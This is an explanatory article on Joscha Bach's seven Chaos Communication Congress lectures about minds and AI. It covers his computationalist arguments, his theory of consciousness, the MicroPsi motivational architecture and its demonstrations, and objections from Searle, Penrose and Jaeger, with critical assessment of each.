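# Joscha Bach's Chaos Communication Congress lectures on minds and AI

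## The lectures, the speaker and the Congress

Between 2013 and 2024, the cognitive scientist and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Joscha Bach gave seven lectures about minds at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly gathering of hackers in Germany. They belong to a series he calls "From Computation to Consciousness". Its central claim is that a mind is a system that processes information, and that people will come to understand minds by building one. Bach therefore treats AI mainly as a way of doing philosophy and psychology, and only secondarily as a technology.

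### The venue and the speaker

The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, has held the Congress since 1984. It falls between Christmas and New Year's Eve, and DW's *Chaos Computer Club* compares it to a trade fair for hackers. The organisers speak of a four-day conference on "technology, society and utopia" in the Chaos Computer Club's *38th Chaos Communication Congress* (2024), and of the biggest hacker gathering in Europe in the Chaos Computer Club's *Talks*. By 2012 the Congress had outgrown its Berlin venue with more than 4,500 visitors, according to Wikiwand's *Chaos Communication Congress*. Five years later it met in Leipzig, and Hegemann (2018), in *Best of 34C3*, put attendance at 15,000. (The label 34C3 means the thirty-fourth Congress; 30C3 was the one in 2013.)

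Computer security fills much of the programme, but many talks cover other subjects. The 2017 talks covered the protocols behind contactless card payments, but also climate models, taxation and distilling spirits at home. *38c3*, a regular visitor's account of the 2024 meeting, describes "hackers of all denominations" and mentions about ten members of the writer's research group, some of whom gave talks. Bach's audience therefore knew a good deal about programming and included some professional researchers, though probably few people in it studied minds.

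When his employer at the time reposted the lectures, Bach (2020) explained in *How to Build a Mind* that he was drawn to the Congress by its smart and curious listeners and a format free of academic habits. He said that he had put ideas into words there that he would not have set down anywhere else, and that the talks try to answer the questions with which he had entered academia. In the first lecture, *How to Build a Mind*, he used that freedom to go from Descartes through the theory of computation and the size of the human genome to the nature of emotion in under an hour, a range that few journal articles would attempt. This breadth limited the depth, and Bach promised at the outset to give "very very short and superficial answers" to five large questions.

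Bach studied computer science and philosophy in Berlin and New Zealand and received his doctorate from the Institute of Cognitive Science in Osnabrück in 2008, according to the Chaos Computer Club's speaker page *Joscha*. He has held research posts at Humboldt University of Berlin, the MIT Media Lab, Harvard and Intel Labs, and worked at the start-up Liquid AI when he gave the two most recent lectures.

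### The series

Each lecture has its own main question:

- *How to Build a Mind* (30C3, 29 December 2013): what would a specification for a mind have to contain? Bach thought human-level AI very likely and its date unknowable, since "the specs are not fully done yet", as he put it in the Chaos Computer Club's *How to Build a Mind* (2013).
- *From Computation to Consciousness* (31C3, 28 December 2014): what kind of information-processing system is a mind? In the Chaos Computer Club's *From Computation to Consciousness*, Bach proposes this as a replacement for the more confusing question of how a physical universe can give rise to minds at all.
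- *Computational Meta-Psychology* (32C3, 29 December 2015): how do minds create meaning, and why do they take up irrational beliefs? Joscha Bach (2015), in *Computational Meta-Psychology*, compares some belief systems to viruses that spread through a population for their own benefit.
- *Machine Dreams* (33C3, 29 December 2016): how does a brain produce the world that its owner experiences? In the abstract, which TheTVDB's *Machine Dreams* (2016) reproduces, Bach describes ordinary waking experience as a dream that the senses keep in check.
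- *The Ghost in the Machine* (35C3, December 2018): how can a system that merely regulates its dealings with its surroundings come to have a self and be aware? Joscha Bach, in *The Ghost in the Machine*, defines intelligence here as the ability to create models.
- *Synthetic Sentience* (37C3, 28 December 2023): can AI become conscious? The occasion, in the Chaos Computer Club's *Synthetic Sentience* (2023), was the success of large language models, AI systems trained mainly to predict text.
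- *Self Models of Loving Grace* (38C3, 28 December 2024): what is a self, and what would it mean for a machine to feel? Joscha Bach (2024), in *Self Models of Loving Grace*, also asks whether people can "debug" their own identities.

The gaps in the sequence appear to be real. The Chaos Computer Club's *Events* for 2017 and *Events by track* for 2019 list no lecture from the series, and no numbered Congress took place between 36C3 in 2019 and 37C3 in 2023. The numbering of the lectures is inconsistent, however. The 2018 lecture was the fifth at the Congress, and Bach introduced it as such, but his repost in *The Ghost in the Machine* (Bach, 2020) presents it as the sixth and last. An eighth Congress lecture, accepted for 39C3 in 2025, was cancelled after the publication of Bach's emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to C3VOC's *Tech-Transcendentalism as Hypermodern Myth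 and Neofeudal Ideology*.

### Why AI should explain the mind

Bach began the 2013 lecture by arguing that the most interesting question in all of cultural history is how the mind works, and that the answer has to come from AI. He granted that the usual reasons for working on AI, such as self-driving cars and soccer-playing robots, have their merits. He based his argument on a comparison with physics. Physicists write their theories in a formal language, and a computer can simulate a theory once it is complete in every detail. A theory of mind should meet the same standard. Someone who explains a decision as the result of memory, attention and desire acting together, for example, should be able to write down how the three interact as a program, which will fail to work if the explanation has a gap.

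All this presupposes computationalism, the view that a program can capture a mind. A waiter can add up a restaurant bill in his head, on paper or with a till and get the same sum, because the result depends on the steps and not on the material that carries them out. A computationalist thinks the same is true of seeing, remembering and fearing, and that neurons are one of several materials that could carry them out. Bach has changed how he labels the milder and bolder versions of this view. In the 2013 lecture, "weak" computationalism already meant that minds are computer programs, and "strong" computationalism added that the physical universe computes too. A year later, in the programme for 31C3, "strong" computationalism was the claim that the mind is a computer, and the claim about the universe had become "universal" computationalism. The 2013 usage is clearer because it separates a claim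 about minds from a much larger claim about physics, and a person can accept the first and reject the second.

Bach wants to build a cognitive architecture, a design for a whole mind that specifies how perception, memory, motivation and action fit together. For example, a cook who is on the phone smells smoke, remembers the pan, cares more about the dinner than the conversation, and puts down the phone. A program that only recognises smoke, or only plans meals, handles only part of this, while an architecture has to specify how the parts produce one sensible action. Soar and ACT-R are two long-established cognitive architectures. In slides for a course at MIT, Bach (2015) objects that such classical designs treat thinking as an isolated ability to solve problems. In his own architecture, MicroPsi, needs play a large part.

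The larger aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of problems people can. A chess computer can beat its owner but only plays chess, while the owner uses the same mind to play chess, calm a child, read a lease and learn a new card game. In 2013 Bach complained that AI research kept producing "chess playing toasters", excellent at one task and useless at others, and called for tests that a system could pass only by having a mind. Two years later the host who introduced him at 32C3 promised the audience "proper AI" and no deep learning, which is the technique of training large neural networks and the basis of today's language models.

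The argument's demand for precision is sound, and it is the most useful thing in the 2013 lecture, because a theory has to be stated precisely before anyone can turn it into a working program. But the comparison with physics leaves out the step in which physicists check a simulation's results against measurements before accepting the theory. A working program shows that a set of mechanisms is enough to produce some ability, but not that people produce it in the same way. Bach wrote in his abstract for the 2023 lecture that language models match many human abilities and yet "work in very different ways than our minds". So an engineer could build a very capable machine and still learn rather little about people. To explain the human mind by recreating it, researchers would also need evidence that the copy works internally like the original.

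Bach also addressed the worry that sharing the planet with something smarter than people might be dangerous. He replied that intelligence alone gives nobody a reason to get up in the morning or seek power. Those drives come from a motivational system, which evolution built into humans and which AI designers could build quite differently. He expected the important AIs to belong to corporations, governments and other large organisations, which already have non-human goals and more power than any individual, and he concluded that AI adds no really new danger. That conclusion does not follow, because if organisations already act against human interests, a tool that makes them far more capable could make an old danger much larger. His point about motivation is stronger, but the difficulty then becomes who chooses an AI's motives and how well they succeed.

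### The complaints about other disciplines

Using AI to explain the mind raises the question of what is wrong with the disciplines that already study it. In 2013, Bach spent a few minutes criticizing three of them, and the audience applauded.

Philosophy, Bach said, has no tools for testing complicated theories, because any philosopher who developed some "got a real job in a real department". Philosophers have to appeal to intuitions, so an argument's success depends on its audience, whereas a program runs or fails regardless of what the audience thinks. He has a point, but his joke implies that philosophers did develop such tools, and his own lecture supports this. He urged everyone to read Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which he thinks already contains most of the important questions of AI, and which Turing published in *Mind*, a philosophy journal. The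 exchange between the two fields has continued. In a 2017 article for the American Philosophical Association's newsletter on philosophy and computers, White and Tani use experiments with robots to distinguish simulated consciousness from what they call formal consciousness, and they expect such experiments to become increasingly important to the philosophy of mind.

Bach criticised neuroscience by comparing it to studying flight through birds. Someone could examine birds, then their feathers, then the feathers under an electron microscope, and never discover aerodynamics. He argued that neuroscientists likewise study how neurons work, when the right level for understanding a mind is information processing. This is a fair warning against mistaking detail for explanation, but it overlooks a good deal of the field. The neuroscientist Christof Koch defends a general theory of consciousness, and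 researchers have used it to build a clinical "consciousness meter", according to the Harvard Division of Science's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2020). Koch addresses the same question as Bach but reaches the opposite answer, claiming in his book's subtitle that consciousness "can't be computed". Other neuroscientists are close to Bach. In *My Research*, Seth lists a 2019 talk on perception as "controlled hallucination", which is very nearly the thesis of *Machine Dreams*.

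Bach argued that psychology began well but became too cautious about theory. Wundt, Fechner and Helmholtz ran experiments and developed theories about emotion and will. Then came psychoanalysis, whose claims nobody could disprove, and psychologists who wanted to be scientists reacted by studying only behaviour they could observe. Behaviourism has faded, but Bach thinks this caution remains. Psychologists still want one hypothesis per experiment, he said, and "you cannot sell a theory" to them. He argued that a system as complex as a mind needs a theory with many free variables. But free variables also let a poor theory fit any result, so psychologists have reason to be cautious. Some, such as John Anderson, who developed ACT-R, do build large theories. Bach has since acknowledged that psychology has some solid results. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he called the measures of a general factor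 in intelligence relatively robust, while noting how hard it is to get measurements that replicate.

Bach softened these complaints considerably before the talk ended. He told the audience that computer scientists "cannot do it alone" and advised them to learn linguistics, neuroscience and philosophy of mind. He had said at the start that his main goal was to recruit as many of them as possible for AI, which may explain the tone.

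### Kinds of support

Bach moves quickly between stronger and weaker kinds of support for his claims. In 2013, for instance, he explained that very different formal models of computing can simulate one another and so can compute the same things. Mathematicians have proved this for the models he named. His further claim that a mind is also such a system depends on philosophical argument.

Bach said that the human genome, at about 775 megabytes, fits on a CD-ROM. That figure follows from roughly 3.1 billion letters at two bits each. Since only a small part of the genome concerns the nervous system, he argued, the instructions for growing a brain must be shorter than Microsoft Windows. He repeated the comparison at 32C3, where Elektor reported it. The genome's size limits how much information the genes can contribute, but it is a much poorer guide to how much work a programmer would face, because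 the genes rely on chemistry and a growing body to do most of the construction, and an adult mind also contains what the person has learned. Bach concluded only that the task is "not hopeless" and declined to predict a date. He said he knew as a software developer that nobody can estimate the time for a project without a full specification.

Bach also told a story in which a student who points out a mistake on the blackboard is thanked in computer science but not in philosophy. In another, Germans who find that they are bad at mathematics become teachers and pass their fear of it on to children. The second story illustrates the idea that people seek out subjects in which they can reduce uncertainty and avoid those in which they cannot, but Bach gave no figures for teachers or pupils, so the story is not evidence for the idea.

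By the standard Bach set at the start of the series, working programs should count most. In 2013 he reported two implementations of his architecture, an early one in Java from about 2003 and a lighter one in Python that ran in a web browser, and added that "we're not done yet". The unsolved problems included language, attention and keeping the system stable for more than a day or two. He saw enough work for hundreds of doctoral theses and thought the urgent problems would take about the next 15 years.

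## The philosophical argument: minds, knowledge and consciousness as computation

Bach's programs were unfinished, so his claim that a program could be a mind had to rest on argument. He gave the fullest version of that argument in 2013 and added theories of knowledge and consciousness in the later lectures.

### From Turing machines to minds

The argument starts from the mathematics of the 1930s. Alan Turing described a minimal computer, now known as a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol, looks up in a table what to do, writes a symbol and moves one place left or right. Alonzo Church's lambda calculus only replaces marked letters in a string and has no moving parts. For example, applying the expression λx.xbx to the letter a gives aba. Joscha Bach likened this to copy and paste and preferred it as a picture of computation because it does not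 make people think of cogs.

From there the argument takes five steps:

1. These two systems and the other general models of computation that Bach named have equal power, as mathematicians have proved.
2. Any model that people find in future will have the same power. This is the Church-Turing thesis. Bach told his audience that nobody can prove it, though it is widely accepted.
3. A brain processes information, and a program can reproduce what its neurons do. This is an empirical assumption with partial support.
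4. Perceiving, feeling and thinking consist in this processing, so a mind is a program that the brain runs. This is a philosophical assumption, and it gives weak computationalism in Bach's 2013 sense.
5. The universe computes too, which gives strong computationalism. This is a further assumption.

To support his claim about brains, Bach pointed to computer models of neurons. The most detailed ones closely reproduce a real neuron's inputs and outputs, and even the crude neurons of artificial networks can learn associations. He added that such networks are Turing complete, meaning that they can compute whatever a Turing machine can. This shows that a large enough network can do at least as much as a computer, but his argument depends on the reverse, that a brain does nothing a computer cannot. His only evidence for that is how closely the models match real neurons.

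In a programme text published by the Chaos Computer Club in 2014, Joscha Bach left open whether hypercomputation is possible, that is, whether anything can compute what no Turing machine can. He wrote that the nature of minds depends on the answer. In later lectures he explained why he doubts that it is possible. His 2015 lecture describes mathematics as "the kingdom of specification" and computation as "the kingdom of implementation". A mathematician can define infinite objects that nobody could construct, whereas a computation proceeds step by step from a starting state. Bach infers that brains compute, because they exist and so something has implemented them. This inference depends on the unstated premise that nature can implement only what a step-by-step rule can produce.

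Different kinds of computer are also equally powerful only if they have unlimited memory and time. Real machines have neither, which is why Bach said that minds are "fundamentally less than Turing machines". A Turing machine with a fixed length of tape and a fixed number of steps can compute some functions that a similarly limited lambda calculus cannot, and vice versa. A fixed number of neurons does not correspond neatly to either set of limits. Imitating one kind of machine on another takes extra memory and time. So even if every mind is a program, a particular computer may run it too slowly to be useful, for example to catch a falling cup.

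Bach argues for strong computationalism on the grounds that people never encounter matter directly. They receive only information, which he defines as "discernible difference", and construct space, time, objects and other people from its regularities. He concludes that the universe is a generator of patterns and that mind and matter are both constructions from information. But his argument is about what people can know, and it does not settle what exists. A weather station, for example, also receives only readings, but this does not show that the weather is made of readings.

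### Mills, cheese and quantum physics

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would see parts pushing one another and nothing that could explain a perception. Bach replies that computer science has changed what a machine is. In the 2014 programme text he defined machines as stable causal arrangements that change their surroundings in regular ways, which covers economies and ecosystems as well as clockwork. A visitor to a mill-sized chess computer would find no chess among the cogs either, because the chess lies in how the parts work together. This is a good answer for chess, because programmers can spell out what playing chess requires, but nobody has yet done the same for feeling pain.

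Bach suspects that people resist the idea for cultural reasons. He calls their attitude "crypto-dualism", a remnant of the Christian belief that the real self lives outside the physical world, as a *World of Warcraft* player lives outside the game. He may be right about the cause, but a belief with a religious origin can still be true.

John Searle updated Leibniz's objection by pointing out that a Turing machine could be built from water pipes, or from cats, mice and cheese. He found it ridiculous that such a machine might see or feel. In Bach's summary, Searle attributes the brain's ability to do so to the intrinsic powers of biological neurons. Bach discussed the Turing machine example instead of Searle's better-known Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules.

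He put human memory at about 10^15 bits. Cats and mice are unreliable, so he allowed three cat-mouse-cheese units for each bit, with 10 grams of cheese per unit:

10^15 bits × 3 units × 10 g = 3 × 10^16 g = 30 billion tonnes of cheese.

Bach estimated that the units would cover all of Hamburg, where the Congress was meeting, to a height of four kilometres. Hamburg's area is about 755 square kilometres, so each unit would have roughly one litre of space, which is too little for the cats. "Maybe it thinks," Bach said, and the audience applauded.

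The joke's serious point is that people who find a thinking cheese machine absurd are probably picturing a few cats in a room, so their intuition does not apply to a system the size of a brain. Bach did not claim that his own intuition proved more than Searle's, since he thinks intuitions are not worth much. But the calculation covers only storage, not how the cats would process what they store, and a library also stores a great deal without thinking. Above all, the calculation does not explain why the right organisation would produce experience, which is what Searle wanted to know.

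The physicist Roger Penrose holds that understanding and feeling are beyond any computer and that the brain produces them through quantum processes. Bach replied that ordinary computers can simulate quantum processes, though very slowly. Quantum computers do some calculations faster but cannot calculate anything that ordinary computers can't, so they cannot supply an ingredient that computation lacks. He accused Penrose of wrapping one mystery in another. This reply works against appeals to standard quantum mechanics, but Penrose expects a future theory of how quantum states collapse to contain something that no computer can calculate, and Bach did not address that. The lack of good evidence for such a theory is a better reason to set the proposal aside.

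Bach dealt more quickly with philosophers who use Kurt Gödel's work to argue that people can settle questions that no formal system can. He showed the audience a multiple-choice riddle about the probability of guessing its own answer, and said that neither computers nor he could solve it. The riddle may have no right answer, whereas Gödel constructed statements that are true but that a given system cannot prove. The philosophers would still have to show that people can reliably recognise such truths, including those about their own reasoning.

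### What a robot can know

If minds are programs, their input is their only source of information about the world. Bach illustrated this in 2015 with his earlier work on robot football. Real robots are heavy and expensive, so his group also simulated the pitch and its physics and connected the robots' software to simulated bodies, where it worked just as well. A robot cannot tell which pitch it is on, because it receives only sensor data. Bach argued that people are biological robots in the same position, who have never seen matter or another person and only receive signals along their nerves. In that year's argument over a photograph of a dress, some people saw white and gold and others saw blue and black because their brains made different guesses about the lighting from the same data.

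What is the best way for such a robot to work out what its world is like? Bach credits Ray Solomonoff with the answer, in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every program that would have produced the data so far, and gives a program n bits long the weight 2^(−n), so that each extra bit halves it. In symbols, for a string of data x,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely extend another program in the sum. The probability that the next digit is 1 is then M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

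Suppose the robot has seen 0101… for a thousand digits. A short program that prints 01 forever gets a large weight. A program that alternates for a thousand digits and then prints only zeros fits the data equally well, but it has to specify where to switch. If that takes ten more bits, it gets about a thousandth of the weight, so the robot expects the pattern to continue. This weighting is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

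No computer can carry out the method exactly. Some programs run for ever without producing the data, and Turing proved that no general procedure can distinguish all of these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can approach the right values by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how far off it still is. Bach therefore regards all real learning as an approximation to Solomonoff's method. He also said mathematicians have proved that no method can do better. The proof assumes that a computable process, possibly with some randomness, generates the data, which is close to assuming Bach's strong computationalism.

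A learner can predict its surroundings without knowing the rule of the whole universe. In his 2018 lecture, Joscha Bach illustrates this with the Mandelbrot set, an infinitely detailed shape that a very short formula generates. Someone living inside it would not know the formula, but could notice that the nearby spiral keeps turning left and shrinking until it meets another spiral, and could use such local laws to predict the neighbourhood quite well. Similarly, a brain finds that blips on the retina move together, interprets them as a moving dot, and eventually perceives people talking in a three-dimensional room.

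The mind generates this room itself, as one of the "dreams constrained by sensory data" that Bach described in 2016, in the programme text at TheTVDB. Two years later he said that the circuits that produce dreams at night also produce waking experience, and that this can be shown, though he did not demonstrate it. He used the idea to reconcile two old philosophies. Idealists hold that everyone lives in the dream of some higher mind. Bach agrees that we live in a dream, but he says the dreamer is the brain of a primate in a physical universe.

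The word "constrained" is important because a sleeper can dream of walking through a wall, but a waking person who expects to do so will soon have to revise the model. The dream thesis is compatible with people knowing a good deal about their surroundings, so it does not justify Bach's stronger statement that minds cannot know objective truths outside mathematics.

### The conductor and the story

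Bach's "conductor theory" of consciousness, which he presented at the 2016 Congress, explains how the dream stays coherent. In a 2022 interview for Intel, he compared the mind to an orchestra of about 50 brain areas, each of which listens to its neighbours and plays along. The orchestra can play without a conductor, as in free jazz, but the conductor's job is to create coherence. For example, when someone wakes in a hotel and reaches for the bedside lamp at home, their movement and memory briefly conflict with what they see. On Bach's theory, consciousness is the process that attends to this conflict and resolves it.

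In 2018 he connected this with learning. A tennis player who wants to improve one stroke changes only that stroke, because the whole brain cannot be retrained after every match. The player stores the situation with the expected result, recalls it when the result is known, and keeps or reverses the change. This requires a record of what the player was attending to, and Bach defines consciousness as the memory of what attention contained. He distinguishes memory of the scene that attention held together, memory of using attention, and memory of attention turning on itself. Since the brain can take hundreds of milliseconds to process sensory input, he concluded that it constructs conscious experience afterwards, as a story about its interactions with the world.

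The self is a character in this story. The record of attention links a person's separate activities into a biography ("I was that, I did that"), and the brain attributes them all to one agent. In reply to a question, Bach said that a small part of the brain guesses what the other parts are doing and creates a story that is "largely not true". He thinks this can be useful to know, because people who suffer from incompatible ideas of who they are may be able to change them. In the 2024 programme text, he asked whether a person could even extend the self to a non-biological material.

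Bach told another questioner in 2018 that a machine would need an attentional system that records what it attends to, and that consciousness would follow as a side effect of learning this way. But he expected the machine's consciousness to be temporary. People stop paying attention to whatever they have mastered, so an AI much cleverer than people might find the best method for everything and no longer need consciousness.

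The difficulty is that a log of attention is easy to program, and a web server that records every request presumably feels nothing. Bach answers that neurons feel nothing either. In his view, the brain's model contains a self and represents that self as having experiences, and there is nothing more to having them. His theory depends on a represented pain being a real pain. Bach asserts this in the lectures without quite arguing for it, which leaves room for Leibniz's objection that someone who walked through a thinking machine as if through a mill would find nothing to explain perception.

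### The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis

Bach and Hikari Sorensen later developed the theory in an essay, "The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis", for the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC). According to the talk outline in Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach delivers “The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis” at Future Day 2026*, the hypothesis has two parts. The first is that biological consciousness is best understood as a self-organising algorithm. The second is that people can recreate the conditions in which organisms discover this algorithm on modern computers, using a software layer that allows similar self-organisation.

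*Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, by Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee, describes the institute's account of human consciousness as resting on three principles. Consciousness comes early and helps a mind to grow; it makes the mind's contents coherent, as a "cortical conductor", an idea kept from the lectures; and it is a perception of perceiving that happens in step with the perception itself. In 2018, Bach described consciousness as a memory assembled after the fact and treated it as a side effect of attention-based learning. The institute's account now makes it simultaneous with what it perceives and a prerequisite for a complex mind. This gives a clearer answer to the question Bach raised at the 2023 Congress, whether general intelligence needs consciousness, because minds like ours would need it at the start if they have to grow.

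CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* proposes to evaluate the hypothesis by building and analysing artificial systems instead of relying on behaviour alone. Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, outlines one such programme, which would study how a shared self-model forms among many learning systems in a self-organising simulated environment. Behaviour is a poor guide because language models learn from what people have written about their experiences. According to the summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach presents "Machine Consciousness and Beyond"*, Bach said in 2025 that current models only simulate experience on the basis of human texts.

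Such experiments could show whether self-organising software develops a process that makes it coherent and perceives its own perceiving. Repeated failure under well-chosen conditions would count against the claim that computers can recreate this process, although a defender could always blame the conditions. Success would show that the function can arise in a machine, but only someone who already accepts that consciousness is that function would conclude that the machine feels anything. Safron and colleagues are sympathetic, but think that consciousness also requires a physical or virtual body with which a system acts on its surroundings. They think it may also need hardware with brain-like feedback loops, which would rule out running it on an ordinary computer.

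### Jaeger's objection

The biologist Johannes Jaeger, who co-hosted a workshop against "tech-transcendentalism" that C3VOC lists for the 2025 Congress, rejects the whole approach. In *Comparison of Organism and Algorithmic Capabilities*, extracts from his essay "Machine Metaphysics and the Cult of Techno-Transcendentalism", he accepts the Church-Turing thesis as a solid foundation for the theory of computation but objects to extending it to physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a computer can exactly simulate every physical process. Jaeger says there is no evidence for this separate conjecture. Classical physics and general relativity use real numbers, most of which no program can calculate.

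This is a fair objection to presenting strong computationalism as established, but it does not refute the view, since physicists may use real numbers for convenience and no measurement has infinite precision. It also does not affect the weaker claim about minds, which requires only that a program can reproduce whatever matters for thinking.

Jaeger's deeper argument comes from biology, and he makes it most fully in *The Cyborg Myth*. In a computer, software and hardware are separate by design. The same program runs on many machines, no program builds the machine it runs on, and engineers supply the functions of both from outside. A living cell has no such division. Its proteins work only if they fold correctly, which requires the right acidity and salt concentrations in the fluid inside the cell. Molecular pumps in the cell's membrane maintain this fluid, and the pumps are themselves folded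 proteins. Each process therefore depends on the others for its existence, and the cell keeps regenerating the rules by which it works. Jaeger concludes that nobody can list in advance all the states a cell might enter. He draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued mathematically that no simulation can capture everything an organism might do.

This argument threatens Bach's premise that a program can reproduce what neurons do. Neuron models copy electrical inputs and outputs, but real neurons also grow, respond to hormones and interact with other kinds of cell, and what a neuron contributes depends on its history. Jaeger uses this point against a thought experiment by Hans Moravec and David Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one by one with devices that do the same job. If nobody can fully specify that job, there is no way to know that the devices do it.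 He accepts that systems with a very different chemistry might support a mind, provided that they build and maintain themselves as cells do.

Bach (2025), in *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In the interview, which is not a reply to Jaeger, Bach describes life as self-organising software that runs on biological hardware. He considers a pattern that keeps rebuilding its own cells the best example of software. This answers Jaeger's objection that programs do not organise themselves, but it assumes the separation of software from hardware that Jaeger denies.

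Jaeger has shown that computationalists are guessing when they say which properties of a neuron matter, but not that thinking depends on the properties they leave out. Meteorologists can forecast rain with simulations even though they cannot list every state of the atmosphere, and a simulated brain might likewise reason while missing much of what cells do. Jaeger would reply that simulated rain is not wet, so the dispute returns to whether thinking is more like rain or arithmetic. He is also inconsistent about what could settle the matter. He writes that nobody can test computationalism by experiment, even in principle, but later challenges its defenders to replace the neurons and prove him wrong.

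## The proposed design of a mind, compared with brains and working AI

In 2013 Bach sketched a design for a program that could be a mind. He described it in more detail in a book and a series of papers, and implemented parts of it in software.

### The parts of the design

In the 2013 lecture, Joscha Bach illustrated the design with his own position on stage. A situation model represents what is going on now, such as a hall, an audience and a half-finished talk. A protocol memory records earlier situations. The things that are always present in this record, such as the speaker's own abilities, form the self-model, while those that keep changing count as the environment. The mind also uses the record to learn kinds of objects and people, and typical sequences of events.

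This knowledge provides a frame for interpreting the present. Bach knew that he was giving a talk and what people expected of him, whereas a two-year-old in his place might be confused or start exploring. The frame includes expectations, such as Bach's knowledge that he would finish in about 15 minutes. A mental stage holds imagined events, where a speaker can try out a joke before telling it. Action selection connects perception with action, and a motivational system determines which motive controls behavior.

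The motivational system is the most distinctive part. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence*, a comparison of cognitive architectures, *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), finds that MicroPsi works out in the most detail where goals come from. Bach starts from four groups of built-in needs:

- **Physiological:** food, water, rest, an intact body and a tolerable temperature.
- **Social:** acceptance by others, and "honour", the need to keep to one's norms when nobody is looking. He later added caring for others, romantic affection and dominance.
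- **Cognitive:** competence, which rewards learning a skill, and the reduction of uncertainty.
- **Aesthetic:** pleasant sights and sounds, and finding better structure in one's own ideas, as in an elegant proof.

The psychologist Abraham Maslow arranged needs in a hierarchy, but in Bach's model they all compete at once, so a person may miss dinner to help a friend. Bach's *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* proposes that the mechanisms behind personality are also mainly motivational. For instance, someone whose need for acceptance returns quickly after being met will seek a lot of attention.

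### From a need to a goal

Nobody is born wanting to give a lecture, so a mind has to learn its goals. Bach (2015), in *Modeling Motivation in MicroPsi 2*, describes how. Suppose a thirsty agent can store 100 units of water, stops working at 20 and has 40 left. Then:

urge = |target − current level| = |100 − 40| = 60

urgency = |target − current level| / |target − critical level| = 60/80 = 0.75

The agent multiplies the urge by a weight that reflects how much water matters compared with its other needs. Past experience has linked thirst with ponds, so the urge makes ponds easier to notice and remember. If there is one nearby and drinking would not disturb anything important, the agent drinks. Otherwise it subtracts a selection threshold from the urge, which stops it from constantly switching between tasks. If thirst is still stronger than the current motive, the agent interrupts what it is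 doing and looks for a familiar way to reach water. If it knows none, it tries to make a plan. It then compares its motives:

strength of motive = expected reward × urgency × probability of success / cost

The strongest motive controls what the agent does. If planning fails, the agent gives up on water for the moment, but its need for exploration grows, which may lead it to an unknown pond. When it finally drinks, its water level moves towards the target and produces a pleasure signal. This signal strengthens the links from thirst to the pond and to the steps that led there, so the pond becomes a goal. Displeasure works in reverse, teaching the agent what to avoid.

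This is a plausible account of how a few fixed needs could lead to many different goals. But much of the intelligence is in the planning step, where MicroPsi 2 used only a simple hill-climbing planner. Such a planner chooses whatever looks like an immediate improvement, so it can get stuck when every route to the goal first makes things worse.

The model also has at least 60 adjustable numbers, not counting any for hunger or thirst. Each of its nine social, cognitive and aesthetic needs has four, and each of six further settings has at least four. With so many, a researcher could fit the model to almost any personality after the fact, so researchers need to test whether it predicts behaviour in advance.

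### Feelings as settings

Bach said in 2013 that one of the first questions to draw him to AI was how a system could feel anything. His answer is that a feeling is a configuration of the whole system, and that storing a number labelled "fear" is not enough. The settings include arousal, the selection threshold, whether attention points outwards or inwards, and the resolution, or level of detail, at which the mind works.

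When someone runs for a train, high arousal makes her faster, and a high selection threshold makes her hard to distract. Urgency lowers the resolution, so she misses details, and she checks her surroundings less often. In Bach's theory, feeling rushed consists of these changes together. More complex emotions, such as jealousy and pride, arise when a state like this is directed at something the person cares about.

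The theory explains well why feelings affect perception, memory and action together. Whether it also explains why they feel like anything depends on the argument about consciousness in the previous section. In his 2024 programme text, Bach places emotion in a self-model that the motivational system reconfigures. In 2019, he and two colleagues had acknowledged that their agents had no self-model that could give them access to their own feelings. By his 2024 account, those agents therefore did not have emotions, even though they had emotional settings.

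### What MicroPsi did

MicroPsi is based on the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, which covers motivation and complex problem solving. In *MicroPsi 2*, Bach (2012) describes agents that learn about their surroundings and search them for resources. He also wanted to model emotions and human problem solving. The group developed the first version from 2003 to 2009, and it reached about 60,000 lines of code. An early MicroPsi Project web page listed planning, language and the control of real robots as future work, and the group later used the software to control robots. In 2012 Bach described the rewritten version as "still fragmentary", and in 2015 its agents still lacked the full set of needs.

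The clearest demonstration concerns perception. Bach and Herger (2015), in *Request confirmation networks for neuro-symbolic script execution*, built an agent that recognises places in the computer game Minecraft. It sees only a small patch of the scene at a time, 16 by 16 points, and has to move this patch around. A neural network first learns which visual features occur in the patches. The agent then treats each place as a hypothesis, such as "this is the bridge", and tests it as follows:

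1. The unit for the bridge sends a request to the units for its features.
2. The first of these moves the agent's gaze to a certain point and checks for its feature, while the others wait their turn.
3. If every check succeeds, the last unit confirms the hypothesis. If one fails, so does the hypothesis.
4. If all known hypotheses fail, the agent scans the scene and forms a new one.

No central program directs this, because each unit responds only to messages from its neighbours. In a test, the agent learned all the fixed locations on its route, stopped forming new hypotheses and then recognised every location. This shows the mechanism works, but Bach and Herger did not compare it with other methods and were still working on recognising a scene from a different angle. The test also did not involve the motivational system.

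Evidence that the design resembles a human mind is harder to find. The closest comparison used Dörner's own program, PSI, which explored a simulated island with 45 locations and 80 items to collect. Human players did the same and earned money for each item. PSI scored about as well as the humans but played differently, moving around much more and handling objects much less.

Bach and two colleagues also applied the model to emotions. They hand-labelled events, such as a success or a rejection, in videos of actors and had the model display the emotional states that should follow. They found the results plausible but accepted that this did not show the model to be psychologically correct. Other AI researchers have borrowed the model. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes a doctoral project that gave a version of it to simple virtual agents exploring a 3D world, and calls this line of work "in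 some ways crude and oversimplified", though useful for connecting emotion with the rest of a mind.

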